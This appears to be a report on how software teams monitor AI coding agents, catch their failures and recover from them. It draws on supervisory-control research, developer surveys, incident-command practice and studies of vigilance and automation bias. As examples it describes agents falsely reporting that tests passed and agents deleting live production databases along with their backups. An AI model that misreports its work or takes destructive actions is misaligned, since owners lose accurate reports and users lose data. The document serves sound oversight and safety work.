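# Human monitoring and recovery from failures of AI agents in software teams

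## Agents, software delivery and the supervisor's job

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as editing files or running commands, to reach a goal a person set. It is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text and code. Software teams now use agents to write code, change live systems and investigate outages, work that engineers used to do by hand. People are still responsible for the result, so they have to notice when an agent has gone wrong, stop it and repair any damage it caused.

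People supervised automated systems before language models existed. Engineers call this work supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in, without carrying out the task by hand. Pilots work this way with autopilots, and plant operators with automatic controllers. Much of what researchers know about human monitoring comes from cockpits and control rooms, so how well it applies to software teams depends partly on how similar their work is to that of pilots and plant operators.

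### From request to production

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers correct a delivery address after ordering, and an engineer gives the job to an agent. The change passes through eight steps on its way to production, the live system that customers use, and a person can intervene at each step.

1. Task. The engineer writes down what should change and what must not: customers may edit the address until the parcel leaves the warehouse, and the agent may not touch the payment code. Whoever gives the task and answers for the result is the agent owner. The wording of the task, and the permissions that go with it, are the owner's first means of control.
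2. Plan. The agent reads the existing code and lists the steps it will take. The owner can correct the list before a single file changes.
3. Edits and commands. The agent changes files and runs commands, for instance to install a library or fill a test database with sample orders. Depending on its settings, it pauses before some of these and asks for permission. The owner's decision to allow or refuse such a step is action approval. The owner can also interrupt unprompted.
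4. Tests. The agent runs automated tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as expected. The owner can read the output, add a missing case or run the tests again.
5. Pull request. The agent submits its edits as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone checks before it joins the shared code. The owner can close it or send the agent back to work.
6. Code review. A colleague reads the proposed change and accepts it, asks for corrections or rejects it.
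7. Deployment. The team installs the new version on the servers that customers use, often on a few of them first. Engineers can halt the release or order a rollback, a return to the earlier working version.
8. Monitoring. Dashboards and automatic alerts track errors, response times and failed orders. An alert goes to the on-call responder, the engineer on duty, who begins the repair. If the fault disrupts or endangers the service, the team has an incident.

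Mistakes are generally harder to fix the later someone intervenes. A supervisor can correct a mistake in an agent's plan with one sentence. After deployment, the same mistake may already have sent parcels to the wrong houses, and rolling back the software won't return them. Releasing to a few servers first limits the blast radius, which is how much of a system and how many users one faulty change can affect.

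Real teams depart from this sequence. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) found that 10.5% of the respondents who gave the size of their organisation work alone, and many of them presumably have no colleague to do the review. Large companies also use agents in the later steps. Libnanews' *Developers*, a news report on the profession, relays a technical note of August 2026 in which Uber attributes more than 70% of its pull requests to agents. Uber also uses agents to review code, handle test failures and analyse alerts, but engineers still validate the work or take it over at certain points. This is Uber's account of its own systems, and the number of pull requests is a poor measure of the amount of code, since a request may change anything from one line to a thousand.

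### Four kinds of failure

An agent fails when its actions or statements leave the owner's goal unmet, cause damage, or mislead the people who rely on them. The address change can go wrong in four ways, and each needs a different check.

An agent may write wrong code. For example, it might build a page that lets customers edit the delivery address after the parcel has left the warehouse, and every test would pass because nobody wrote one for that case. A careful reviewer could still find the mistake in the pull request.

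A harmful action may leave no trace in the code. Suppose the agent, while preparing sample orders, runs its clean-up command against the live database and deletes real orders. The pull request looks the same as it would have without the accident, so code review can't catch it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, distinguish the code an agent produces from the actions it takes along the way, since a command can delete data and reading a file can expose secrets with no sign of either in the finished code. The owner can prevent the damage at action approval, but after that the team depends on monitoring.

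Another failure is the false report of completion. For example, an agent may report that all tests pass when it has skipped the ones for foreign addresses. Even if the code is correct, the owner is using false information to decide whether to look further. The remedy is to read the test output itself instead of the agent's summary.

Finally, a person may follow an agent's wrong advice. Suppose orders start failing one night, and the on-call responder asks an agent for the cause. The agent blames an overloaded payment service and recommends a restart. The restart cuts off the payments that were still going through and doesn't fix the real cause, a full disk. Because the responder did the restart, no permission request appeared, and the only safeguard was the responder's ability to doubt the diagnosis.

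These kinds of failure can combine. A false report makes wrong code more likely to get through review, because a reviewer who believes the tests passed has less reason to look for errors.

### Sheridan's five stages

The standard description of a supervisor's work comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who developed it for automated systems such as autopilots and industrial robots. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, summarise his framework as five stages:

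- Plan: the supervisor learns how the process and the automation behave, then settles the goals, the constraints and the overall strategy.
- Teach: the supervisor turns the plan into instructions for the system.
- Monitor: the supervisor observes the system at work and judges whether it is progressing as intended.
- Intervene: the supervisor revises the instructions or takes more direct control.
- Learn: the supervisor reflects on what happened and on earlier decisions, and uses the lessons in later planning.

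Two loops connect the stages. The inner loop runs from intervening back to teaching, as when the owner sees the agent editing the payment code, stops it and rewrites the instruction. The outer loop runs through learning to the next plan. For example, the owner notes after a job that the agent confuses the test database with the live one, and gives it no access to the live one for the next task.

Planning and teaching take place mostly in the first two steps of the delivery sequence. Monitoring covers everything after that, including the live service. There, the person watching may be an on-call responder who had no part in the planning and has to work out what the agent was supposed to do.

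Sheridan's systems largely carried out goals or instructions that people had specified. Park and colleagues point out that a coding agent decides much more of the method itself, exploring the code, running commands and changing several files from a short description. An owner who writes "let customers edit the address" has taught the agent very little about how to do it, and whatever the instruction leaves open becomes something to check later. Park and colleagues therefore rework the five stages into seven for coding agents.

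### Bainbridge's argument

Sheridan's framework describes what a supervisor has to do. The classic case for doubting that people can do it is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. By an irony she meant a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

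Automation leaves the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little support for doing them.

The operator still has to monitor whether the automatic system is working correctly and, when it isn't, call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault.

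Both skills depend on use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and oscillates around the target. Since physical skills deteriorate without practice, an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". People recall what they use often, and they acquire knowledge of the process only by applying it and seeing whether it worked, so classroom teaching alone isn't enough. Operators also keep a mental picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Those on manual control would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over suddenly has no such picture and decides on minimal information.

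When a person takes over, something is already wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions, so that person ought to have above-average skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Monitoring is also difficult. Experiments going back to the 1940s have found that people can't pay attention for long to a display where almost nothing happens. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, no person can check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which is a poor check if human judgement was inadequate to begin with. Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

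Together, these premises lead to her paradox that automation leaves the operator with a job that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone still running the process. Operators get less practice as automation improves, so the most reliable systems may need "the greatest investment in human operator training". *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the idea to the field's usual remedies of training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problem they were meant to reduce.

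Bainbridge cites studies for several of these steps but does not test her argument, and parts of it fit software badly. Programming involves diagnosis, but it has no close counterpart to steering a plant by hand. Bainbridge also grants that people who are not under time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers", and reviewers can take the time to read a pull request properly, whereas on-call responders have to deal with an outage quickly. Her argument is therefore much stronger for on-call responders than for reviewers, at least as long as reviewers do take that time.

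She also makes an exception for processes with frequent alarms, because their operators get plenty of practice at controlling the process and thinking about it. An agent that needs correcting several times a day may similarly keep its owner's skills up. The problem would arise with an agent that rarely errs, because its owner would get little practice.

Bainbridge also worried that the automated systems of her day, watched over by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". This concern is quite relevant to software in 2026, since most of today's agent owners learned to program by hand. Finding out whether their skills are already declining would require measuring them directly.

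### How many developers use agents

Surveys can provide evidence on only the first of Bainbridge's premises, that the routine work moves to the machine. They consistently show that use is widespread and growing, but their estimates of how widespread differ.

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives the highest figure. Of more than 15,000 professional developers who answered between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. JetBrains, which sells coding agents, set quotas by region and reweighted the answers by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its products. In the previous year's edition, *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), it conceded that some bias might remain after such weighting because its users might have been more likely to respond.

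The 2026 annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries between June and August. Of the 17,464 people who answered the question on AI use, 65.9% ticked "assistants or agents". That category includes tools that only suggest code, so the share using agents proper may be lower. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% used no AI tools. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the respondents are volunteers, reached mainly through Stack Overflow's own site, blog and email list, and that comparison with earlier years is unsafe because the question on AI use changed in 2026.

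Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller poll that repeated a question from the 2025 survey, reports that 59% of 1,100 respondents used agents at work in April 2026, up from 31% in 2025. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. But the question covered work of any sort, "development or otherwise", and the respondents included executives, researchers and students. The share using no AI at all also rose, from 14% to 21%, which suggests that the two samples differed in more than the date. It is believable that agent use rose, but the exact size of the increase is less reliable.

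The gap between 59% and 90% comes partly from whom each company surveyed and perhaps partly from timing. JetBrains found that the share of developers using one agent, Claude Code, rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% in May–July.

Developers can use agents every week and still delegate very little. In *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains asked the same respondents how much of their code agents wrote. According to ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？*, a Japanese trade report, developers said that agents alone had written an average of about 47% of their code in the previous month. They had written 38% themselves with AI help and 27% without it. These averages add up to more than 100% because JetBrains computed them from the midpoints of broad answer bands. About 22% of developers let agents write more than four fifths of their code. That share was 25% among those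 with six or more years of experience and 18% among those with one or two. The heaviest delegators are therefore disproportionately people who had years of practice first, like Bainbridge's former manual operators.

Developers use AI far less to run software than to write it. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% used AI to generate code in areas they knew and 61% to debug, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. In the April poll, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% said they blocked agents from making system changes without approval. These are self-reports, and a developer who clicks "allow" without reading could truthfully give either answer. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, a Chinese news report on JetBrains' full 2026 results, 58% of developers said they now spend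 more time reviewing what AI produces.

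## The people who detect and repair agent failures

Naming an owner for an agent establishes who is accountable for the result, but the owner may be unable to see a failure, understand it or access the system that needs repair. In a software team, these abilities are often spread across several people. Detecting and repairing failures involves seven roles, and one person may hold several.

| Role | Must see | Must know | Must be allowed to |
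|---|---|---|---|
| Agent owner | The agent's plan, commands and test output | What the task is for and what the agent must leave alone | Interrupt the agent, refuse a step, withdraw the change |
| Code reviewer | The complete change and the original task | How the surrounding code works | Block the change |
| Engineer who sets permissions and tests | Every account, password and database the agent can reach | Which actions nobody can undo | Narrow the agent's access, make tests compulsory |
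| On-call responder | Alerts, the state of the service, recent changes by people and agents | How to limit damage before anyone knows the cause | Roll back a release, cut off an agent without asking its owner |
| Incident commander | Who is working on what, and how far the damage extends | Whom to call and how to run a response | Assign tasks, bring in other teams, forbid uncoordinated changes |
| Expert on the affected system | The system's detailed logs and its data | How the system works inside and what its backups contain | Repair the system and restore data |
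| Leader of the analysis afterwards | The full record, including the agent's log and the wording of the task | How the team normally works | Question everyone involved and get fixes onto the schedule |

The agent owner may never look at the live service, and the on-call responder learns about the agent's task only if someone recorded it where she can find it at night. The engineer who sets the agent's permissions may never watch it work, but those permissions largely determine how much damage the agent can do.

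### What agent owners do

Researchers have studied agent owners more closely than the people who repair live systems after an agent's mistake. To rework Sheridan's five stages, Park and colleagues observed 19 developers with at least three years of professional or research experience. Each brought a task from a current project, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system, and worked on it for about 40 minutes with their usual agent while thinking aloud. Each then drew a diagram of how they had supervised it. The researchers drafted a framework from the first eight sessions and checked it against the other eleven, dropping one stage and adding one loop along the way. The result has seven stages:

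- Plan: the developer writes down goals, limits and criteria for success, and revises them until satisfied, often with the agent's help. The agent can act on this text directly, so Sheridan's separate step of teaching the machine before it starts mostly disappears.
- Monitor: the developer reads the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as they appear, and sometimes sends a further instruction without stopping it.
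- Wait: the developer leaves the agent running and does something else. One participant planned the next task, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Sheridan's model has no such stage.
- Review: the developer inspects the finished work by reading the code, running tests or trying out the new feature. Sheridan counted this as part of monitoring.
- Teach: the developer tells the agent what to correct.
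- Manual fix: the developer makes the correction by hand, usually because that is quicker than explaining it.
- Update assets: the developer writes lessons into files or shared documents that guide the agent in later tasks. This stage is optional. It replaces Sheridan's learning stage, which was about the supervisor's own understanding.

Developers can plan, monitor and review several times each, and they move back and forth between monitoring and waiting. If they find a fundamental problem while monitoring, they stop the agent and plan again. After a review, they may teach the agent and return the work to it before another review, or fix the work manually and go straight to another review. They use updated assets in the next plan.

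The waiting stage matters most for detecting failures. If the agent runs a harmful command while its owner is busy elsewhere, the owner finds out afterwards or not at all, unless another person is watching or an automatic check is running.

The researchers then applied the framework to Reddit. They collected 41,757 posts from three developer forums between May and August 2026, used a language model to find threads about supervision, and kept the 102 threads with the most relevant passages. These threads had 12,912 comments. The researchers marked 1,114 passages in 30 of the threads, chosen at random. Of these passages, 366 were about review and 204 about planning, but only 73 were about monitoring and 40 about manual fixes.

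Across the stages, developers said they had to keep the agent to their intentions, hold its code to a decent standard and keep understanding code they hadn't written. Many put more work into the plan so they would have less to correct later. Some also handed supervision to other agents. One developer had agents watch for other agents that got stuck, and another had models from different companies check each other's work. A third connected two agents through a relay, which froze and alerted him if anything odd happened. An owner who hands supervision to agents has to decide in advance what the checking agent should look for and when it should call a person.

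Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 developers in July and August 2025 how they oversaw their agents. They distinguish four forms of oversight:

- A priori control: the developer sets the agent's limits and standing instructions before giving it a task. One participant kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
- Co-planning: the developer works out the approach together with the agent and breaks the job into small pieces.
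- Real-time monitoring: the developer watches the agent at work and intervenes when needed.
- Post hoc review: the developer checks and corrects the output after the agent has finished.

Participants talked most about post hoc review and rarely monitored in real time. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small. Agents working on production software typically ran for between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so there was little to watch. That explanation may not hold for longer jobs. One developer in the Reddit threads described leaving agents to run for days, which gives a mistake much more time to spread.

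One of the 17 used an agent that another team had integrated, and that team had probably chosen the model too. He could write a careful task, but someone else had decided what the agent could do. In such a company, the owner needs to know whom to ask for tighter permissions.

Both samples are narrow. Dhanorkar and colleagues work at Microsoft, as did 12 of their 17 participants. Most participants worked for companies with generous AI budgets, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The four forms also partly reflect the structure of the interviews, which covered the time before, during and after an agent's work separately. Park and colleagues introduced Sheridan's model to their participants before asking for the diagrams, which may have influenced the drawings, and 40 minutes is a small part of a software project. On Reddit, 70 of the 102 threads came from one forum for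 Claude Code users, and the selection favoured people who write at length about supervision. The counts of passages show what those people discuss, which may differ from how they spend their time.

Neither study measured whether any of these practices catches more failures. Both mainly cover the work around a coding task, up to the point where the developer accepts the result.

### How Google divides the work in an incident

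The best-known scheme for the repair comes from Google, which adapted it from the Incident Command System, a method that firefighters established in 1968 for managing wildfires. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of its handbook on site reliability engineering (the job of keeping services running), separates four kinds of work:

- Command: the incident commander keeps the overall picture, assigns responsibilities and holds every role that nobody else has taken.
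- Operations: the operations lead works on the fault itself. Only the operations team should change the system during an incident.
- Communication: one person sends regular updates to the responders and to everyone else with a stake in the outcome.
- Planning: someone arranges handovers, files bug reports and records how the system has departed from its normal state, so that engineers can reverse those changes later.

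Google illustrates the need for someone to take command of an incident with an invented engineer, Mary, who is on call when her company's data centres start failing one after another. She reads logs and tries a rollback that doesn't help, while vice-presidents press her to say when the outage will end. A colleague, Malcolm, tries a fix on the live servers without telling her, and they crash after restarting. In the better version, Mary asks a colleague to take command as soon as the second data centre fails, and keeps working on the fault while others report to her.

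An agent with access to the live system could easily do what Malcolm did. It may still be working on its original task, or a helpful colleague may have asked it to try something. Google's rule about who may change the system therefore has to cover agents too, and the commander needs to know which ones are running.

Google's chapter *Incident Response* describes an outage in which customers in Europe could not create clusters (groups of servers) for 6 hours and 40 minutes. The engineer who first noticed the problem became commander by default, but she joined the troubleshooting, and the early responders pursued separate investigations. About two hours after the first alert, a more experienced colleague took over and assigned formal roles. On-call engineers from six teams eventually took part, and no single responder had all the knowledge the repair required. A member of the security team who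 answered a call for help noticed that the component for signing certificates wasn't starting.

Google reports from its own experience that managed incidents end sooner, but it gives no comparison with unmanaged ones. The cluster outage isn't conclusive evidence either, because inadequate logging and the lack of a quick way to return to a known good state also slowed the repair. The scheme is plausible and widely copied, but it has not been experimentally proven.

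In *Incident Management Guide*, a summary of Google's practice, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues assign roles by knowledge of the incident rather than seniority, so a manager may take directions from an engineer who reports to her. They also want the team to begin a written analysis, or postmortem, as soon as the service works again. It covers what broke, how people detected the fault and how they coordinated the repair, without blaming individuals. Others with a stake in the service then review it.

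### Which roles one person can combine

A small team doesn't need seven people. At PagerDuty, whose incident practice Google describes alongside its own, a small incident usually requires only one on-call engineer. That engineer can act as commander until the problem needs more people, and a commander can usually handle communication too. Having the system expert also be the agent owner may even help, since an expert is more likely to know what the agent must not touch.

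Having one person command the incident and lead the technical repair works less well than combining other roles. Great Circle's *Why is it important to separate the Incident Commander and Tech Lead* (2018), written by a practitioner with experience at Google, accepts that people fill several roles early in an incident, but makes an exception for these two because their duties differ so much that one person struggles to switch between them. Calling a second engineer to take one of the roles can restore the attention lost by combining them.

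When the agent owner also reviews the code, the team loses an independent check. The owner already believes that the task was clear and that the agent understood it, so they are less likely to notice if either belief is wrong. GitHub guards against this for its own agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for the change can't give one of them.

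Administrators can weaken review requirements. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces a setting, off by default, that counts Copilot's approval towards the required number of approvals. If a project requires one approval and Copilot gives it, the rule no longer guarantees that a second person has read the change. Administrators can limit the setting to certain files, such as documentation, where it is less risky than in payment code.

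The same problem arises when the owner sets the agent's permissions. An owner in a hurry has a reason to grant more access than the task needs. By default, GitHub holds back automated jobs on Copilot's changes until a person approves them, because those jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes an option that lets administrators remove that step to save time. They may have good reasons to do so, but it is better if someone who isn't waiting for the result weighs the risk.

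An owner who leads the analysis of a failure has to judge his own instructions to the agent. He can write most of the analysis, since he knows the task best, but someone else should be free to question it.

Two engineers can keep most of these checks. One owns the agent's task while the other reviews the change and controls access to the live database, and they swap roles for the next task. If something goes wrong, both have an interest in how the failure is explained, so they should ask someone else to read the analysis. A developer who works alone depends much more on technical limits, such as a database that blocks deletions.

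### A database change fails at night

Suppose the agent at the online shop has to move delivery addresses into a new database table. The owner approves the plan, schedules the job for 1 a.m., when few people order, and goes to bed. A colleague has reviewed the script, but it copies only the domestic addresses, because the foreign ones are in an unexpected format, and then deletes the old table.

The owner is asleep, and the reviewer saw the script but not the live data. The on-call responder notices first, when an alert at 1:20 shows that orders from abroad are failing. She sees the problem only because someone set up a separate alert for foreign orders. Without it, the first person to notice might be a customer in the morning.

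The person who notices a failure should be able to stop the job and cut off the agent's access at once, even before she knows what the agent was doing. The engineer who sets permissions must give her that power beforehand. If only the owner can stop the agent, she has to call him and wait while the job continues.

Under Google's guidelines, the responder can declare an incident if customers can see the fault or if she needs another team's help, and here both are true. A second engineer takes command, closes the shop to new orders and calls the database expert. Going back to the previous evening's backup would erase every order placed since then, so the expert recovers the old table separately and copies over only the missing addresses. The responder may have no access to the backups, and perhaps she shouldn't, because a tired person could do a lot of damage with it.

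The commander decides when to reopen the shop, after the expert has confirmed that the addresses are complete and the responder has seen test orders go through. Similarly, in a 2017 incident, PagerDuty's commander confirmed with the on-call engineers that every service had recovered, then declared the incident over and assigned the postmortem. The owner should decide separately, with the reviewer and the engineer who controls the permissions, whether the agent may try the address change again. That decision can wait until the team knows why the script missed the foreign addresses.

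Companies often promise to keep automated systems safe with a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in or approves what the system does. The phrase suggests that one person could do everything the shop's team did that night. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes what happened when one person tried to do all of that work.

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a record of what already exists, but Grigorev had left that record on his old computer, so Terraform began to build everything a second time. Human oversight worked up to this point, as Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, asked why it was there and cancelled the job.

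He then told the agent to delete the duplicates and fetched the old record from the other computer. He didn't notice that the agent had replaced the current record with the old one, which described the live platform for his online courses. He had chosen to manage that platform in the same setup, against the agent's advice, to save a few dollars a month. When the agent proposed deleting everything listed in the record, he thought the step was logical and let it run. At about 11 p.m. he found that the course platform was down. The database, which held two and a half years of students' work, was gone, along with its automatic backups.

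In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says that he teaches Terraform and knew the project extremely well. His problem was that he relied on the same mistaken belief about what the record contained when he gave the task, set the permissions and judged the agent's proposal. A colleague might have shared that belief, but having to approve the deletion would have given them a reason to ask what was on the list.

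Grigorev couldn't do the repair alone either. Amazon's cloud service, which hosted the platform, still held a copy of the database that he could not see. He paid for a higher level of support, and the support engineer had to pass the case to an internal team. He got the data back about 24 hours after the deletion, rebuilt the database from it, and put the platform back online. He also wrote the analysis of his mistakes.

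An agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, and the hosting provider's system then wiped the backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that the provider had kept separate disaster backups, and that its staff restored the data within 30 minutes of the provider's chief executive reaching PocketOS's founder.

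One person can handle a failure that is small, visible and reversible with that person's own access. In both of these cases, the customer's access was not enough, and recovery depended on someone at the hosting company who could reach a copy of the data. The cases show that one person is not always enough, but not how often one person is, because both made the news and nobody reports it when an engineer spots a bad command and refuses it.

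## Why people miss failures in systems they monitor

Grigorev was at his computer when the agent proposed to delete everything in the record, and he let it run. He had misunderstood one file, but people also miss failures for more general reasons, which psychologists have studied since the Second World War. Attention fades during long periods of monitoring. People check a system less when it usually works, and they may follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. They tend to overlook things that rarely appear. Researchers have mostly studied these problems in separate experiments, with participants including students, pilots and radiologists.

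### Hits, misses and false alarms

Looking for faults has four possible outcomes. A hit is a fault that the person reports, and a miss is a fault that the person doesn't report. A false alarm is a report of a fault where there is none, and a correct rejection is making no report when nothing is wrong.

Suppose a team checks 1,000 changes written by agents, and 20 of them (2%) are faulty. If the reviewers catch 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly flag 10% of the 980 sound ones, they find 16 faults, miss 4, and raise 98 false alarms. Only 16 of their 114 objections, about one in seven, are justified. If they caught only 50% of the faults, they would miss 10.

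The reviewers' hit rate could fall from 80% to 50% for two reasons, which signal detection theory separates. The theory assumes that everything a person examines gives some amount of evidence for a fault. Faulty items give more evidence on average, but some sound items look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The decision criterion, written c, describes how much evidence the person requires before reporting a fault. If both kinds of item follow normal curves of equal width, researchers can calculate sensitivity and criterion from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

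d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher c means more reluctance to report.

In the example, the reviewers start with a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. They may become stricter about what counts as a fault but stay just as good at telling faulty changes from sound ones. If c rises to 1.06, hits fall to 50% and false alarms fall from 98 to about 17. Or they may get worse at recognising faults while still flagging 10% of the sound changes. If d′ drops to 1.28, hits also fall to 50%, but the reviewers still raise 98 false alarms. Ten faults escape in both cases, but reviewers who have become too strict need a reason to object more often, while those who have lost sensitivity may need rest, better tests or more knowledge of the code. For this reason, *Beyond detection rate* criticises experiments on attention that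 report only the share of signals people detect.

The stricter criterion spares the team 81 pointless discussions but lets through 6 more faults. It is tempting because the team notices the discussions immediately and the faults only later.

Parasuraman and Riley, who studied how people use and neglect automation, found that frequent false alarms commonly lead people to ignore or underuse a system. Designers often set alarms without considering how rare the fault is. If an alert goes off for 10% of healthy events and nearly all events are healthy, most of its alerts will be false.

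### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British Air Force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his test, described in *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*, participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in short, equal steps for two hours. They had to respond whenever the pointer jumped twice the usual distance. Their performance declined after half an hour. People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

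*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on how vigilance declines over time. It reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's experiments. Urging participants to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling engineers to watch their agents more carefully may therefore achieve very little.

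Researchers still disagree about what changes during a watch. In the 1960s, Broadbent and Gregory found that people became stricter about reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less able to detect one. Swets reviewed about 30 further studies in 1977 and concluded that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the decline in detections. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

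In an experiment published in 1979, Parasuraman tried to identify the conditions that cause the loss of sensitivity. Four groups listened to sounds for three 15-minute blocks, at either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some participants listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others heard a series of tones and reported any that was slightly louder than usual, so they had to compare each tone with one they remembered. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which suggests that participants adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Sensitivity fell only in the group that judged loudness at the faster rate.

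Later evidence made the loss of sensitivity look more common. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a decline in the vast majority. The average effect was 0.71, in units of random variation in performance. But Klein and Feltmate point out that a participant who looks away or daydreams reports nothing during that time. Hits and false alarms both drop, so the calculation may show a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity when the person just wasn't paying attention. The decline is well established, but its cause is less certain.

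Security monitoring is probably the closest case in computing. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes analysts who spend long periods investigating alerts about suspicious network traffic one by one, though most are false. An engineer who watches an agent's log for an afternoon does similar work. The vigilance decrement is much less relevant to agent runs of a minute or less, since Mackworth's decline took half an hour to appear. It is also less relevant to reviewers, who can pause whenever they like, and to on-call responders, who wait for an alert instead of watching a display.

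### Automation complacency

A person may also stop checking because an automated system already checks. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little when it usually works. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this complacency makes people miss failures.

In one experiment, 40 participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated routine was meant to detect system malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

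After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation had changing reliability. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference, so they were able to recognise the failures. With the other tasks present, they probably gave their attention to the flying and the fuel, and looked less often at the gauges that the automation was already monitoring.

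Agent owners are in a similar position when they do something else while an agent works. The automation in the flight simulation was itself a monitor, so its nearest equivalent in software is a set of automated tests or an agent that checks another agent's work. An owner who relies on such a check may miss the faults it fails to detect, even those the owner could easily have found by looking.

The experiment also suggests that uneven performance keeps people alert. Agents often handle one task well and fail at a similar one, which may help their owners stay alert. But in the simulation, the automation's reliability changed on a fixed schedule, and its failures were visible on the gauges. If an agent's failures stay hidden, its owner may believe that it performs consistently well.

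Experience with the task reduces complacency only partly. In a 1998 experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than nonpilots, but both groups showed complacency. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers had a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they did the whole job by hand.

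### Automation bias

Automation bias is relying on an automated system's recommendation, or on the lack of one, despite evidence that the system is wrong. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished two kinds of mistake. People make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation.

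Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in a simulated flight with a false automated alert to shut down an engine. Every pilot who received the alert shut the engine down. Yet in an interview, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine in response to such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle. Surveys in which developers say they check their agents' work may be similarly unreliable.

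The on-call responder who restarts the payment service on an agent's advice makes an error of commission. Overlooking the full disk because the agent didn't mention it would be an error of omission. Aviation experiments differ on which kind is more common. Two found more errors of commission than omission, while another found omissions in 55% of cases and no errors of commission. The rates seem to depend heavily on the task and on how easily people can see contrary evidence.

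*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) mentions a related effect called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. When an agent investigates an outage faster than the responder can, it will usually offer a diagnosis before the responder has formed one.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that an automated system had failed to detect, so adding a second person won't necessarily help. In another of their experiments, participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. This gives some support to naming an owner for an agent, as long as the owner is accountable for correct results as well as quick ones.

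Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. An error of omission can look just like complacency, because in both cases the person didn't check. Errors of commission are easier to distinguish from complacency because they require a recommendation, which a person may follow even after looking at the contrary evidence.

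### When faults are rare

People can miss rare faults even when they have just started work and have no automation to rely on. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which participants searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it was present in 50% of the images, and 30% of the time when it was present in 1%.

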